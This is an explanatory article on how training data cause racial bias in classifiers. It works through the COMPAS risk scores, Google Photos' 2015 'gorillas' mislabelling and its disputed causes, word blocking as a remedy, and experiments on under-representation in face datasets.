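# How training data produces racial bias in photo tagging and criminal risk scores

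## How a classifier learns from examples and where the examples can mislead it

A classifier is a computer program that sorts things into categories, such as photographs that show a dog and those that don't, or defendants who are likely to be arrested again and those who aren't. Developers build most modern classifiers with machine learning. They collect examples for which someone has already recorded an answer, and an algorithm derives a sorting rule from them, so no one has to write the rule by hand. The rule can work much better for some people than for others, and in several well-known systems, how well it works has varied by race.

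Google Photos, launched in 2015, stores people's pictures and automatically tags them with what they show. Within weeks of its launch, it had tagged a picture of two Black people as "gorillas". COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by the company Northpointe, gives criminal defendants a risk score, a number that ranks how likely they are to be arrested again. American judges consult such scores when deciding bail and sometimes sentences. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), an analysis for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. A long dispute about racial fairness followed.

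### From examples to a decision

The examples from which a model learns are its training data. Each example usually pairs some inputs with a label. Take one photo and one defendant. The photo reaches the computer as a long list of numbers giving the colour at each point, and those numbers are its inputs. Its label, which a person supplied, is "dog". The defendant's inputs might be age, earlier arrests and the answers to a questionnaire. COMPAS scores, ProPublica reported, derive from 137 questions on matters such as whether a parent ever went to prison; some answers come from the defendant and the rest from criminal records. The defendant's label is "rearrested" or "not rearrested" within, say, two years. (Northpointe did not disclose its calculations to the public, so what follows describes how a learned risk score works in general, and not COMPAS in particular.)

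A model contains adjustable numbers that determine how much each input counts. Before training, these numbers are more or less arbitrary, and so are the model's scores. The training algorithm measures the gap between each score and the example's label, then shifts the adjustable numbers to reduce the total gap. It repeats this until further shifts no longer help. One common measure of the total gap is the sum of squares, Σ(r(x) − y)², where x is an example's inputs, r(x) is the score, and y is the label, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. A score of 0.3 for a defendant whom police rearrested adds 0.49 to the total, while a score of 0.9 would have added only 0.01.

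The best possible score for this procedure is the share of people with the same inputs for whom the outcome occurs, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. If police rearrest 35 of every 100 defendants with a certain age and record, the score that minimises the squared gap for them is 0.35. But hardly any two photos have the same inputs, and few defendants give the same answers to all 137 questions. The model therefore has to estimate the share from examples that merely resemble the new case, and the quality of those examples limits the accuracy of the estimate.

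To turn a score into a decision, a classifier compares it with a threshold that the developer has chosen. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter, which moves an email if the model's estimate of the probability that it is spam exceeds the threshold. In the same way, a new photo with a score of 0.92 for "dog" gets the tag, and the defendant with a score of 0.35 is rated high or low risk depending on the threshold.

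The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the training data can't determine. Suppose a wrong flag does harm a and a missed case does harm b. For a person with score r, the expected harm is a(1 − r) from flagging and br from not flagging, so flagging does less harm when r is above a/(a + b). If the harms are equal, the threshold is one half. Someone who thinks it four times as bad to detain a harmless person as to release one who goes on to a new arrest should set it at 0.8.

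### What the examples stand in for

A classifier learns only from what is in its dataset, which can contain the people, outcomes and inputs that were available instead of the ones that matter.

The people in the data are a sample meant to represent everyone the system will be used on. *Look and You Will Find It*, by Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen, calls this match between data and population "a major assumption in machine learning", and it can easily fail. The textbook's *Introduction* gives the example of Street Bump, an app that the city of Boston used to locate potholes from the motion sensors in residents' phones. Wealthier districts supplied more data because more of their residents owned smartphones. A group is under-represented when its share of the data is smaller than its share of the people the system is used on, or too small to learn from. Even a proportional sample can therefore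 be inadequate. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) points out that if a group makes up 5% of the population, it will also make up only 5% of an accurate sample, and the model will probably be less reliable for that group.

The label stands in for the true outcome, and for the dog photo the two hardly differ. They do differ for the defendant, because a court wants to know whether the person will commit a crime, and nobody has a complete record of crimes. Developers therefore use arrest as a proxy label, which is a recorded outcome used in place of the one that matters. Courts can record some other outcomes directly, such as whether a defendant turned up for trial, as the *Introduction* notes.

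Suresh and Guttag explain that random recording errors tend to cancel out as the data grow, but that label bias, a gap between label and outcome that differs systematically between groups, does not. For example, suppose 20 of every 100 people commit an offence in each of two neighbourhoods. If police catch half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second, the records will show 10 and 5 offenders per 100 residents. A model that fits these records perfectly will rate residents of the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and ten times as much data will only make its estimate of this wrong ratio more precise.

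Suresh and Guttag illustrate this difference with two hypothetical engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that seldom rates female job candidates as suitable. He also collects more data on women, but the model doesn't improve because its labels are human assessments of the candidates, and the new ones are biased in the same way as the old ones. The paper describes the process formally with one function that selects people from the population and another that turns each person's true outcome into a recorded label. Collecting more data changes only the first function.

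One cause can produce both faults. Fraud investigators who check one group's transactions more often will find more fraud in that group, even if the true rates are equal. The sample is then lopsided, and the recorded fraud rate is wrong. Weerts and colleagues simulated this with artificial transactions. They set the true fraud rate at 10% for both men and women but initially trained the model on data that showed different rates. The model then raised false alerts about the sex with the higher recorded rate.

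Finally, an input can stand in for a trait that the developers have left out. Race is not among the 137 COMPAS questions, but leaving a trait out of the data does not remove information about it. *Classification* calls the remaining traces, which may be very faint, "redundant encodings". In the United States, for example, visiting the website Pinterest was slightly correlated with being female. That correlation is useless for guessing one visitor's sex, but a whole browsing history contains many such clues. Suppose two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many independent, normally distributed facts. One fact identifies a person's group correctly 54% of the time, a hundred facts 84% and four hundred nearly 98%. Real facts overlap, so they add less than this, but combining them still improves the guess. Cofone argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an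 Information Problem* that blocking information about protected categories will rarely protect people, because other information takes its place. Prince and Schwarcz add in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that a system without the obvious proxies will use less intuitive ones.

### Process, sample and society

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, sort bias in classifiers into three kinds by origin. Bias in the model-building process enters when people decide what the model should predict and which inputs it gets. Bias in the sample enters when the training data do not represent the population. Social bias can remain even when the other two are absent, because representative data from a society that discriminates will contain that discrimination.

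Suresh and Guttag use finer categories. "Representation bias" is the fault in the sample, and "measurement bias" covers badly chosen or badly recorded inputs and labels. "Historical bias" would remain even if sampling and measurement were perfect. For example, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would be accurate, but people might still object to it. Whether they are right is a moral question, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes that judgement in its definition, under which historical bias exists where a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic and "in principle it should not". The remaining categories concern later stages, such as testing a model on unsuitable data or using it for a purpose it was not built for. A later version of the scheme, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*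 (2022) summarises, adds modelling choices that widen an existing gap in performance.

The two schemes classify arrest records differently. Suresh and Guttag treat arrest as a faulty measurement of crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai count the inequality in arrest data as social bias, although by their own definitions the decision to predict rearrest belongs to the model-building process. The difference affects the remedy. If the problem is the measurement, a better label would fix it. If past disadvantage has also led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods, as Suresh and Guttag allow, then even a perfect record of crime would leave a disparity, and somebody would have to decide what to do about it. Both works agree that better sampling can fix a bad sample but not the other faults.

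### Counting the errors

Deciding whether a classifier treats groups differently requires a way to count its mistakes. The table shows outcomes for 100 imaginary defendants over the two years after a tool rated them.

| | Rated high risk | Rated low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Not rearrested | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group for whom the recorded outcome occurs, here 30%. Among people whom police did not rearrest, the false positive rate is the share the tool rated high risk, here 7 of 70, or 10%. Among those whom police did rearrest, the false negative rate is the share the tool rated low risk, here 12 of 30, or 40%. "Positive" means that the tool predicted the outcome, even if the outcome is bad. "False positive" and "false negative" are easy to swap, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use them correctly early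 in their article but reverse them in its conclusion.

Calibration depends on the columns of the same table. Police rearrested 18 of the 25 people rated high risk, or 72%, and 12 of the 75 rated low risk, or 16%. The tool is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often whatever their group, so a table for defendants of another race would also show 72% and 16%. *Classification* also uses a stricter definition, in which a score of 0.7 means that the outcome occurs for 70% of the people who receive it. Even then, the score describes those people together and guarantees nothing about any one of them.

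Ordinary training often produces calibration without anyone aiming for it. In the textbook's example, a standard model trained to predict income from census survey data for California, Texas and Florida produced scores that were very close to calibrated for White, Black and Asian people. But all these measures are calculated as if the recorded label were true. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, a model that scores residents at 10% and 5% is perfectly calibrated to arrests but wrong about offending in both places.

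### How studies record race and skin tone

Comparing error rates by race also requires a record of each person's race, and that record is another imperfect measurement. "Race is not a stable category" (*Introduction*). The boxes on official forms change, and so do people's answers. In American criminal justice, the person often does not answer at all. In *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024) found through interviews that court files usually copy the police incident report, which reflects what the arresting officer perceived, and that staff have little reason to correct it. When they linked court and prison records to Census Bureau data, which come mostly from people themselves or their families, the recorded race differed for 17% of defendants.

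The disagreement varies widely by group. Agencies recorded more than 94% of White people and more than 96% of Black people correctly, while courts recorded only 15–16% of Hispanic people as Hispanic. Most of the remaining Hispanic people were recorded as White. A comparison between "Black" and "White" defendants may therefore compare Black defendants with a mix of White and Hispanic defendants. The problem affects Florida, which has a large Hispanic population but where agencies label only a minority of Hispanic defendants correctly.

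Studies of images often use skin tone instead of race, since a photo shows tone more directly. Many rely on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that the scale began as a description of how mostly white populations react to the sun, and that it represents darker skin poorly. The newer Monk scale has ten tones and is meant to describe visible colour. Either way, a person has to match a face to a tone, or software has to compute the tone from the pixels, as in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026).

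Neither method is exact. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had three annotators place the same 1,000 people on the Monk scale using a ten-page protocol. On average, two annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone 88% of the time, compared with about 10% and 28% for random guesses. Lighting causes much of the difficulty, since strong light can make a person with the darkest of the ten tones look like the third lightest. Earlier automatic methods did little better than chance on everyday photos. A study that compares broadly lighter with broadly darker faces can tolerate one-step disagreements, except near its dividing line, but a claim about a single tone is much less reliable.

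## The Google Photos mislabelling of 2015 and its disputed cause

Google presented its stand-alone Photos app in May 2015 at its annual developer conference. Executives showed that people could search their pictures for the Eiffel Tower or a breed of dog without sorting them first. In everyday use, the app made many mistakes. It labelled dogs as horses and clocks as hubcaps, and it filed a reporter's picture of a friend's bloody elbow under "food", according to a New York Times blog post reposted on Time.Graphics as *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’*.

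On Sunday 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old programmer in Brooklyn, found that Google Photos had put photos of a friend in a folder called "Gorillas". Alciné and his friend are both Black. He posted a screenshot on Twitter and wrote, "My friend's not a gorilla". In the same screenshot, the app had correctly grouped his photos of airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes, cars and a graduation ceremony, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Alciné added that the error affected only his photos with this friend.

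Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social network Google+, replied within about two hours and asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. Google's first fix did not work, so the company stopped giving the "gorilla" tag to any photo, according to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015). The whole exchange took 14 hours, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). A Google spokeswoman said that the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry". The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reports that Zunger also promised longer-term work on better recognition of dark-skinned faces and on "words to be careful about in photos of people". On 1 July the company said it was still working out exactly how the error had happened, and it has not published a detailed explanation since.

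Accounts of the discovery differ. The BBC described a mislabelled couple, the Time.Graphics repost a single picture, and CBS News "a set of selfies". *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (Metz, 2021) gives the highest figure, more than 80 photos that Alciné had taken of his friend at a concert in Prospect Park nearly a year earlier. Metz reports that a friend had sent Alciné a link to the pictures, while WNYC reports that he was scrolling through his own. *Incident 16*, the AI Incident Database's public record of the case, gives the date as 3 June in one field and 29 June in another. The number of photos is unclear partly because Alciné cut the screenshot short, as the photos were personal, so nobody who saw it could count them.

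The 80 mislabelled photos were all of one person on one occasion, so they are closer to one mistake repeated 80 times than to 80 separate mistakes. They show that the model failed consistently on those pictures, but not how often it failed on other Black users' pictures. Google has never released an error rate.

### Too few photos, too few testers, or something else

Most retellings blame the under-representation of Black people in the training data. The best evidence for this comes from two former Google employees who worked on the technology and were interviewed for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). They said that Google had not included enough photos of Black people in the training data, and that it had missed the problem before launch because it had not asked enough employees to try the feature. Most explanations of the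 episode lack such insider testimony about the product itself, but these accounts are anonymous, were published eight years later and include no numbers.

Zunger gave a different account. Forbes' *Google Photos Tags Two African-Americans As Gorillas Through Facial Recognition Software* (2015) quoted his tweet at the time that the app had "until recently" confused white faces with dogs and seals. In an essay two years later, he wrote that the training data had included a wide range of people of all races. He contrasted this with webcams that could not follow Black faces, whose makers, he wrote, had trained them only on white ones. Zunger had led Google's work on social products, including photos, so he was well placed to know, but he also had a reason to defend that work. He gave no figures and showed no examples of white faces mistaken for dogs or seals.

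Both accounts may be true, because a dataset can include people of every race and still under-represent one group. The phrase "a wide range" implies little more than that the dataset included some Black people.

The labels that photos carry also matter. Metz describes how, in 2017, Deborah Raji examined a pornography-detection system at the image-recognition start-up Clarifai, where she then worked. The company had trained it on pictures from pornography sites and harmless pictures from stock-photo agencies. White people dominated the stock photos but not the pornography, so Black people appeared disproportionately under the pornography label, and the system was learning to identify them as pornographic. Nobody outside Google knows whether its photo collection had a similar fault.

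The dog and seal tags don't settle much either. A tool that mislabels dogs as horses will probably also mislabel some people of every colour as animals. Whether race made a difference depends on how often this happened to each group. If the app gave animal tags to one in a million photos of white people and fifty in a million photos of Black people, Zunger's tweet and the former employees' explanation would both be accurate.

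His words "until recently" lend some support to the claim about testing, because they suggest that somebody at Google had noticed and corrected the errors on white faces, while it was a member of the public who noticed the errors on Black faces. USA Today reported that 2% of Google's employees were Black. If Google had picked 50 testers at random from its workforce, there would have been a 36% chance that none were Black, and with 100 testers the chance would still have been 13%. The real number of testers is unknown, and testers who were not Black could have had photos of Black friends or relatives. Testing can catch this sort of fault. Years later, according to a person who worked at Google at the time, internal tests of the company's Nest home-security camera showed that it mistook some Black people for animals, and Google corrected the problem before any customer had the product.

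In 2015 Alciné tweeted that he understood how such an error happens and that "the problem is moreso on the WHY". He suggested that the error revealed whom Google saw as its target market, which Zunger denied. In *Commercially Encoded Perspectives, Communally Decoded Intent*, Alciné (2025) recalled that some public figures of colour had defended Google by saying it took care to include "diverse people" in its photo collection. He answers that collecting enough data to satisfy a company's internal quality checks does not prevent it from repeating inherited assumptions about how technology works. His example is photography, which its inventors built around white skin. He quotes Earl Kage, a former research manager at Kodak, saying that nobody treated Black skin as a serious problem at the time, and he argues that this changed only when the chocolate industry needed it to. The essay also says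 the episode led him to hide his friend's identity for two years and to move from New York to California.

This criticism concerns more than the number of photos, but it suggests another possible cause. If cameras and photographers capture dark skin in less detail, a model will learn less from a thousand photos of Black people than from a thousand photos of white people. Adding more photos of the same quality would then help less than expected. Zunger similarly conceded in his essay that common standards for a good picture still favour white faces. Neither the criticism nor Zunger's essay shows that this caused the 2015 mislabelling.

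To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need to know how many photos of Black people the training data contained, which labels they carried, and how often the app gave animal tags to people of each group. The most convincing evidence would come from retraining the same model with more photos of Black people and counting the errors again. Google has made none of this public. Experiments on other models can show that a shortage of examples raises errors, but not that it did so here. Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, writes that later errors might come from unbalanced data, annotators who deliberately used racist tropes, or engineers who did not optimise for fairness, and that nobody can tell which without an independent audit. A shortage of photos is the most likely explanation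 for the 2015 errors, because people who worked on the system gave it, but it remains an allegation with no measurement to support it.

### Why training treats this mistake like any other

Whatever the data contained, an ordinary training procedure doesn't distinguish insulting mistakes from others. It reduces the total gap between the model's scores and the labels, and tagging a person as a gorilla adds no more to that total than tagging a dog as a horse. Suppose that in a million photos a model mistakes a dog for a horse 1,000 times and a Black person for a gorilla 10 times. Correcting the 10 gorilla errors would raise its accuracy by 0.001 percentage points, and correcting the 1,000 horse errors would raise it by 0.1, so training will mostly adjust the model to reduce the horse errors.

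The difference between the two mistakes comes from history, not from the pixels. Alciné told WNYC that people had compared Black people to apes since the days of slavery, and that "of all derogatory terms to use, that one came up". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in the same programme that people would have to explain specific mistakes to the machine, and it would take thousands or millions of examples to cover all the kinds of error. That would be slow, but developers can instead add the information by hand, either by giving some mistakes more weight during training or by changing only the rule for when the app shows a tag.

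The second option follows the same reasoning as the threshold for a risk score. Let B be the benefit of a correct tag, C the harm of a wrong one, and p the probability that the tag is correct. Showing the tag brings an average gain of pB − (1 − p)C, and hiding it brings nothing, so the app should show the tag only when

p > C / (B + C).

A correct "gorilla" tag makes a photo slightly easier to find, while a wrong one on a photo of a Black person repeats an old racist insult. If the harm of a wrong tag is 10,000 times the benefit of a correct one, the threshold for applying the tag is a probability of 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. A photo with a 0.999 probability of showing a gorilla would then go untagged, even though 999 out of 1,000 such tags would be correct.

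The ratio of 10,000 is only an illustration, and people will disagree about the right one. Whichever they choose, the rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate at the very top of the scale, and checking that takes many photos. A tester who examines n photos above the threshold and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. To support a claim of 0.9999 accuracy, the tester would need about 30,000 such photos with no errors.

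The probability is also an average over all the photos that receive a given score, so a low overall error rate does not show whom the errors affect. If 10,000 photos pass the threshold, of which 9,999 show gorillas and one shows a Black person, the model's probabilities are exactly right, but its only mistake affects a Black person.

Google Photos is so large that some mistakes are nearly certain. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports that the service has more than 1.5 billion monthly users and trillions of files. If one photo in a billion were tagged wrongly, a trillion photos would include a thousand wrong tags. The number of correct tags grows in the same proportion, so size alone does not change the threshold. But Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The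 New York Times that a single mistake can have "massive social ramifications". If she is right, the harm of a wrong tag extends well beyond the person in the photo, and C has to include all of that harm.

### Blocking the word

Removing a tag has the same effect as setting its threshold above 1, which no photo can reach. A Google spokesman defended the removal to The New York Times with reasoning close to the formula, saying that the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Mitchell also supported removing the tag, "at least for a while". Removal is reasonable if the harm is so large compared with the benefit that the model cannot reliably give a high enough probability to justify using the tag.

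The photo site Flickr made similar errors in May 2015, weeks before Alciné's tweet. Its new automatic tags included "ape" and "animal" on images of Black people and "jungle gym" on images of concentration camps. Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging* reports that Flickr responded by removing some of the words from the software's vocabulary. According to USA Today, one of the people tagged as an ape was a white woman, which fits Zunger's point that such errors are not confined to one race.

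Less drastic measures exist. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch found that Google's image-labelling service tagged a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer as "gun". When the testers put a light overlay on the hand, the tag changed to "tool". Google apologised and, Kayser-Bril writes, now shows "gun" only when certainty is high. This raises the threshold, in line with the formula, and keeps the tag available for actual guns.

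The software could also hide certain animal words whenever it finds a person in the picture, which seems to be what Zunger meant by words to be careful about. This rule would have helped in a case that Kayser-Bril describes, where an iPhone labelled a picture of dark-skinned cartoon characters both "People" and "Animal". For a word like "gorilla", the rule would rarely hide a correct label, since few people are photographed with gorillas. But it would fail whenever the software overlooked the person, which may be what happens in the worst cases.

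Blocking a word prevents only the errors that use that word. In April 2025 the photographer William Damien searched his iPhone for "dog" and got a portrait of his late grandmother, a Ghanaian centenarian. He had edited the picture in black and white to emphasise her dark skin against a white shirt, and he suspects that this confused the software. He writes in PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025) that the error affected one of many pictures of her, but that Apple gave him no way to report it or to remove the picture from the results without deleting it. Apple could hardly block "dog", because it is among the most useful words in a photo search, which makes B in the formula too large. Other products also have their own vocabularies, and in 2021 Facebook showed the prompt "Keep seeing videos about Primates?" to people who had watched a video of Black men, as Michigan Public (2021) reported.

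Blocking the tag also leaves the model unchanged. Google says it has improved the technology since 2015 by working with experts and diversifying its image data. It may well have, but users can't see whether the model would still make the mistake while the tag is off. Collecting better data can cause problems too. In 2019, when Google wanted more dark-skinned faces for a facial-recognition feature on Android phones, its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students for the scans. Google executives called this "very disturbing".

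### Whether the block is still in place

In 2015, Google described the removal as temporary. Wired magazine tested the app in 2018 and found that it still returned nothing for gorillas. Press coverage collected in the AI Incident Database reports that Google also blocked the words "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

The New York Times ran a broader test in 2023. Its reporters collected 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects and searched them with four companies' apps.

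| App | Most animals | Gorillas and other apes and monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Found | Not found |
| Apple Photos | Found | Not found, except where the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape |
| Amazon Photos | Found, mixed with other animals | Found, but a search for gorillas returned many kinds of primate |
| Microsoft OneDrive | Not found | Not found |

The test used too few images (44) to measure accuracy, but it is good evidence of a deliberate block. Google's and Apple's apps were the most capable of the four, and both found lemurs, which are also primates but do not look much like people. Google Lens, a separate tool that searches the web with a photo, did not name a gorilla either. It returned photos of other gorillas as visual matches, which suggests that the software could recognise the animal and that Google had withheld the name. Google confirmed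 that it was blocking these tags. Apple declined to comment, so the only evidence that it did the same is how its app behaved. An iPhone owner had described the same behaviour four years earlier in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a post on Apple's support forum. The owner wrote that a search for "animals" brought up the monkeys but a search for "monkey" did not.

It is unclear whether the block is still in place in 2026, because nobody seems to have published a comparable test since 2023. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an exhibition page, states that the block was still there nearly a decade after the mislabelling, but does not say how anyone checked. Google announced in June 2025 that it was combining the older search with Ask Photos, which uses the company's Gemini models to answer questions about a user's pictures, so a result from 2023 may not hold for the current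 app.

Two reports from 2026 bear on whether Google Photos still blocks searches for "gorilla", but neither settles it. Shah mentions users who complain that Ask Photos struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The old block could be the cause, but the same users report poor results for other simple searches. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports that in August a user got no results for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana" but found the pictures under "hemp". If that is right, Google still blocks some words in photo search. Anyone with a few zoo pictures could test whether "gorilla" is one of them, though an empty result would not show whether the model had learned to tell a gorilla from a person.

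## How too few examples of a group raise and hide its errors

Two former Google employees blamed the "gorilla" tags on a shortage of photos of Black people. Their explanation assumes that a model makes more mistakes on groups with fewer examples in its training data. Researchers have tested this assumption on models they trained themselves, and the results support it for some tasks and contradict it for others.

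### Why training favours the larger group

Ordinary training counts every example equally, so a group's influence on the model depends on its share of the data. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the average error over a population as a weighted sum:

average error = Σ (share of group g) × (error on group g)

Suppose a developer has two models to choose from, and 95% of the examples come from a majority group and 5% from a minority.

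| | Error on majority | Error on minority | Average at 95/5 | Average at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20% | 2.9% | 11% |
| Model B | 4% | 6% | 4.1% | 5% |

Model A's average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%, so a procedure that minimises average error selects A, although A is wrong about one in five members of the minority. If both groups are weighted equally, B has a much lower average error. The two models have the same average error when the minority makes up 12.5% of the data.

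The example depends on a trade-off between accuracy on the two groups. If a third model erred on 2% of the majority and 6% of the minority, it would have the lowest average error whatever each group's share of the data, and the minority's small share would do no harm. Trade-offs are most likely when the groups need different rules and a simple model can represent only one. Large neural networks can represent many rules, but they still need examples to learn them.

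### What a group's own examples add

A developer can offset a group's small share of the data by giving its examples more weight. In the 95/5 dataset, counting each minority example 19 times would give the two groups equal weight. But if the dataset contains 50 photos of the minority, the model still trains on only those 50, and the extra weight also magnifies anything peculiar to them, such as their backgrounds.

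Rolf and colleagues describe this second effect with a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as data grow:

error on group g ≈ σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the number from everyone, and the other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The first term shrinks only with more examples from the group itself, while the second shrinks with more examples from any group. More data does not reduce δ. For example, salaries in two towns might rise with experience at the same rate, but employers in one town add a fixed bonus. Data from either town can be used to estimate the rate, but estimating the bonus requires data from the town that pays it.

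Rolf and colleagues examined five datasets, and a group's own examples mattered much more in some than in others. In one task, a model had to decide whether the bird, horse, plane or car in a photo travels by air or by land. Photos of vehicles barely improved accuracy on animals, and according to the fitted formula, ten times as many animal photos would cut the error on animals to about a third. In another task, a model used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Ten times as many women would reduce the formula's first term for women by only 4%, presumably because much of what predicts a man's income also predicts a woman's.

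These estimates are rough, and Rolf and colleagues warn against taking them literally. In one experiment, they used ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews each to estimate the best mix of two genres for a new set of 40,000. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on the sample.

Whatever the exact values in the formula, a group's first hundred examples reduce a model's error on that group more than the next hundred do. So even a developer who cares only about average error should give a small group a larger share of the training data than its share of the population. The best share is proportional to (population share × σ²)^(1/(p+1)). If two groups are equally hard to learn and p is 0.5, a group that makes up 5% of the population should make up about 12% of the training data.

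The experiments also suggest that developers have some freedom to change the mix of groups without raising average error much. In the air-or-land task, average error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. Between those limits it barely changed, though the errors on each group changed considerably. Giving more weight to a scarce group's examples helped most when the group was nearly absent, but it helped less than a better mix of data did, and it made predictions worse for the book reviews.

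### Balanced and unbalanced face datasets

The experiments on race mostly use faces. *FairFace*, a 2021 paper by Karkkainen and Joo, introduced a set of face photos balanced by race, gender and age. Its main result, as summarised in *D3G* (2025), was that a classifier trained on this set was more accurate on new collections with many non-White faces. This result is expected if under-representation causes the errors.

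Other experiments test face recognition software, which compares two photos and decides whether they show the same person. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tested whether a racially balanced training set is the best one. They built 89 training sets from BUPT-Balancedface, a dataset with 7,000 people in each of four categories (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian). Each set had 5,000 people and 18 photos per person, so only the racial mix differed. They tested every model on 6,000 pairs of faces from each category and measured bias as the variance of the four accuracies (their average squared distance from the mean). The table gives two of the results for a recognition method called ArcFace, with accuracies in per cent.

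| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each category | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% from each other category | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 8.2 |

The slightly skewed set gave a much lower variance at the same average accuracy of 74.8%. But most of the reduction came from lower accuracy on Caucasian faces, which few people would consider an improvement. Some of the reduction may also be due to chance. With 6,000 test pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.6 percentage points, and some nearly identical mixes had quite different variances. For example, moving fewer than 2% of the places from African to Indian faces changed the variance from 13.3 to 10.5. The experiment shows that an equal split is not necessarily the best, but it is weak evidence for any particular alternative.

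Gwilliam and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time, and report that training only on African faces gave less bias than training on a balanced set. The next table shows ArcFace's accuracy for these models. These runs used more people per category than the 89 mixes did, so the figures in the two tables are not comparable.

| Trained only on | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
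|---|---|---|---|---|
| African faces | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Asian faces | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian faces | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian faces | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

A group's own examples matter here. Accuracy on African faces was 85.5% after training on African faces and at most 71.5% after training on any other category, in a task where guessing gives 50%. But the model trained on African faces also did better on Indian faces than the model trained on Indian faces, and the models trained on African or Caucasian faces both did better on Asian faces than the model trained on Asian faces. One possible reason is that faces filled more of the picture in the Asian and Indian training photos than in the test photos.

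Accuracy depended on who was in the photos as well as on the number of photos. Gwilliam and colleagues compared two ways of adding 12,500 photos of people from one racial category to a smaller training set. Adding five photos of each person already in the set almost always raised accuracy more than adding ten photos of each of 1,250 new people. When the added photos showed Caucasian people already in the set, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount on African faces as on Caucasian faces.

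*Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (2020) describes an experiment that removed White people from the same dataset in stages. Even with none left, the model recognised White test faces more accurately than Black or East Asian ones. Under-representation can't explain this advantage, because the training data no longer contained any White people. The White test photos may have been easier to match.

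A face matcher trained on an unbalanced dataset can still work well for a smaller group. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) compared four matchers and found that two did better on African-American faces and two on Caucasian faces. One of the four was trained on a dataset that nobody had tried to balance, and it distinguished pairs of photos of the same person from pairs of different people at least as well for African Americans as for Caucasians. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes how Albiero and colleagues tested whether balanced data would close the gap between men and women by retraining a network from scratch on equal numbers of each, with equal numbers of photos. Gwilliam and colleagues note that the gap persisted.

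### When the balance of groups changed little

A study of image compression shows in more detail what can go wrong inside a balanced set. Neural compression models reduce a photo to a tiny file and then reconstruct it. *Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of these models and found that at very small file sizes, African faces came out lighter than the originals, while other faces changed less. The study measured bias as the largest gap between racial groups in the accuracy of a classifier that judges skin type.

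Qiu and colleagues first trained on CelebA, which consists mostly of white faces. When they replaced it with FaceARG, which has similar numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, the bias fell except at the smallest file sizes. Training on FairFace, which is balanced across seven groups, did not reduce the bias and sometimes increased it. The bias also persisted when they trained only on the African faces in FaceARG.

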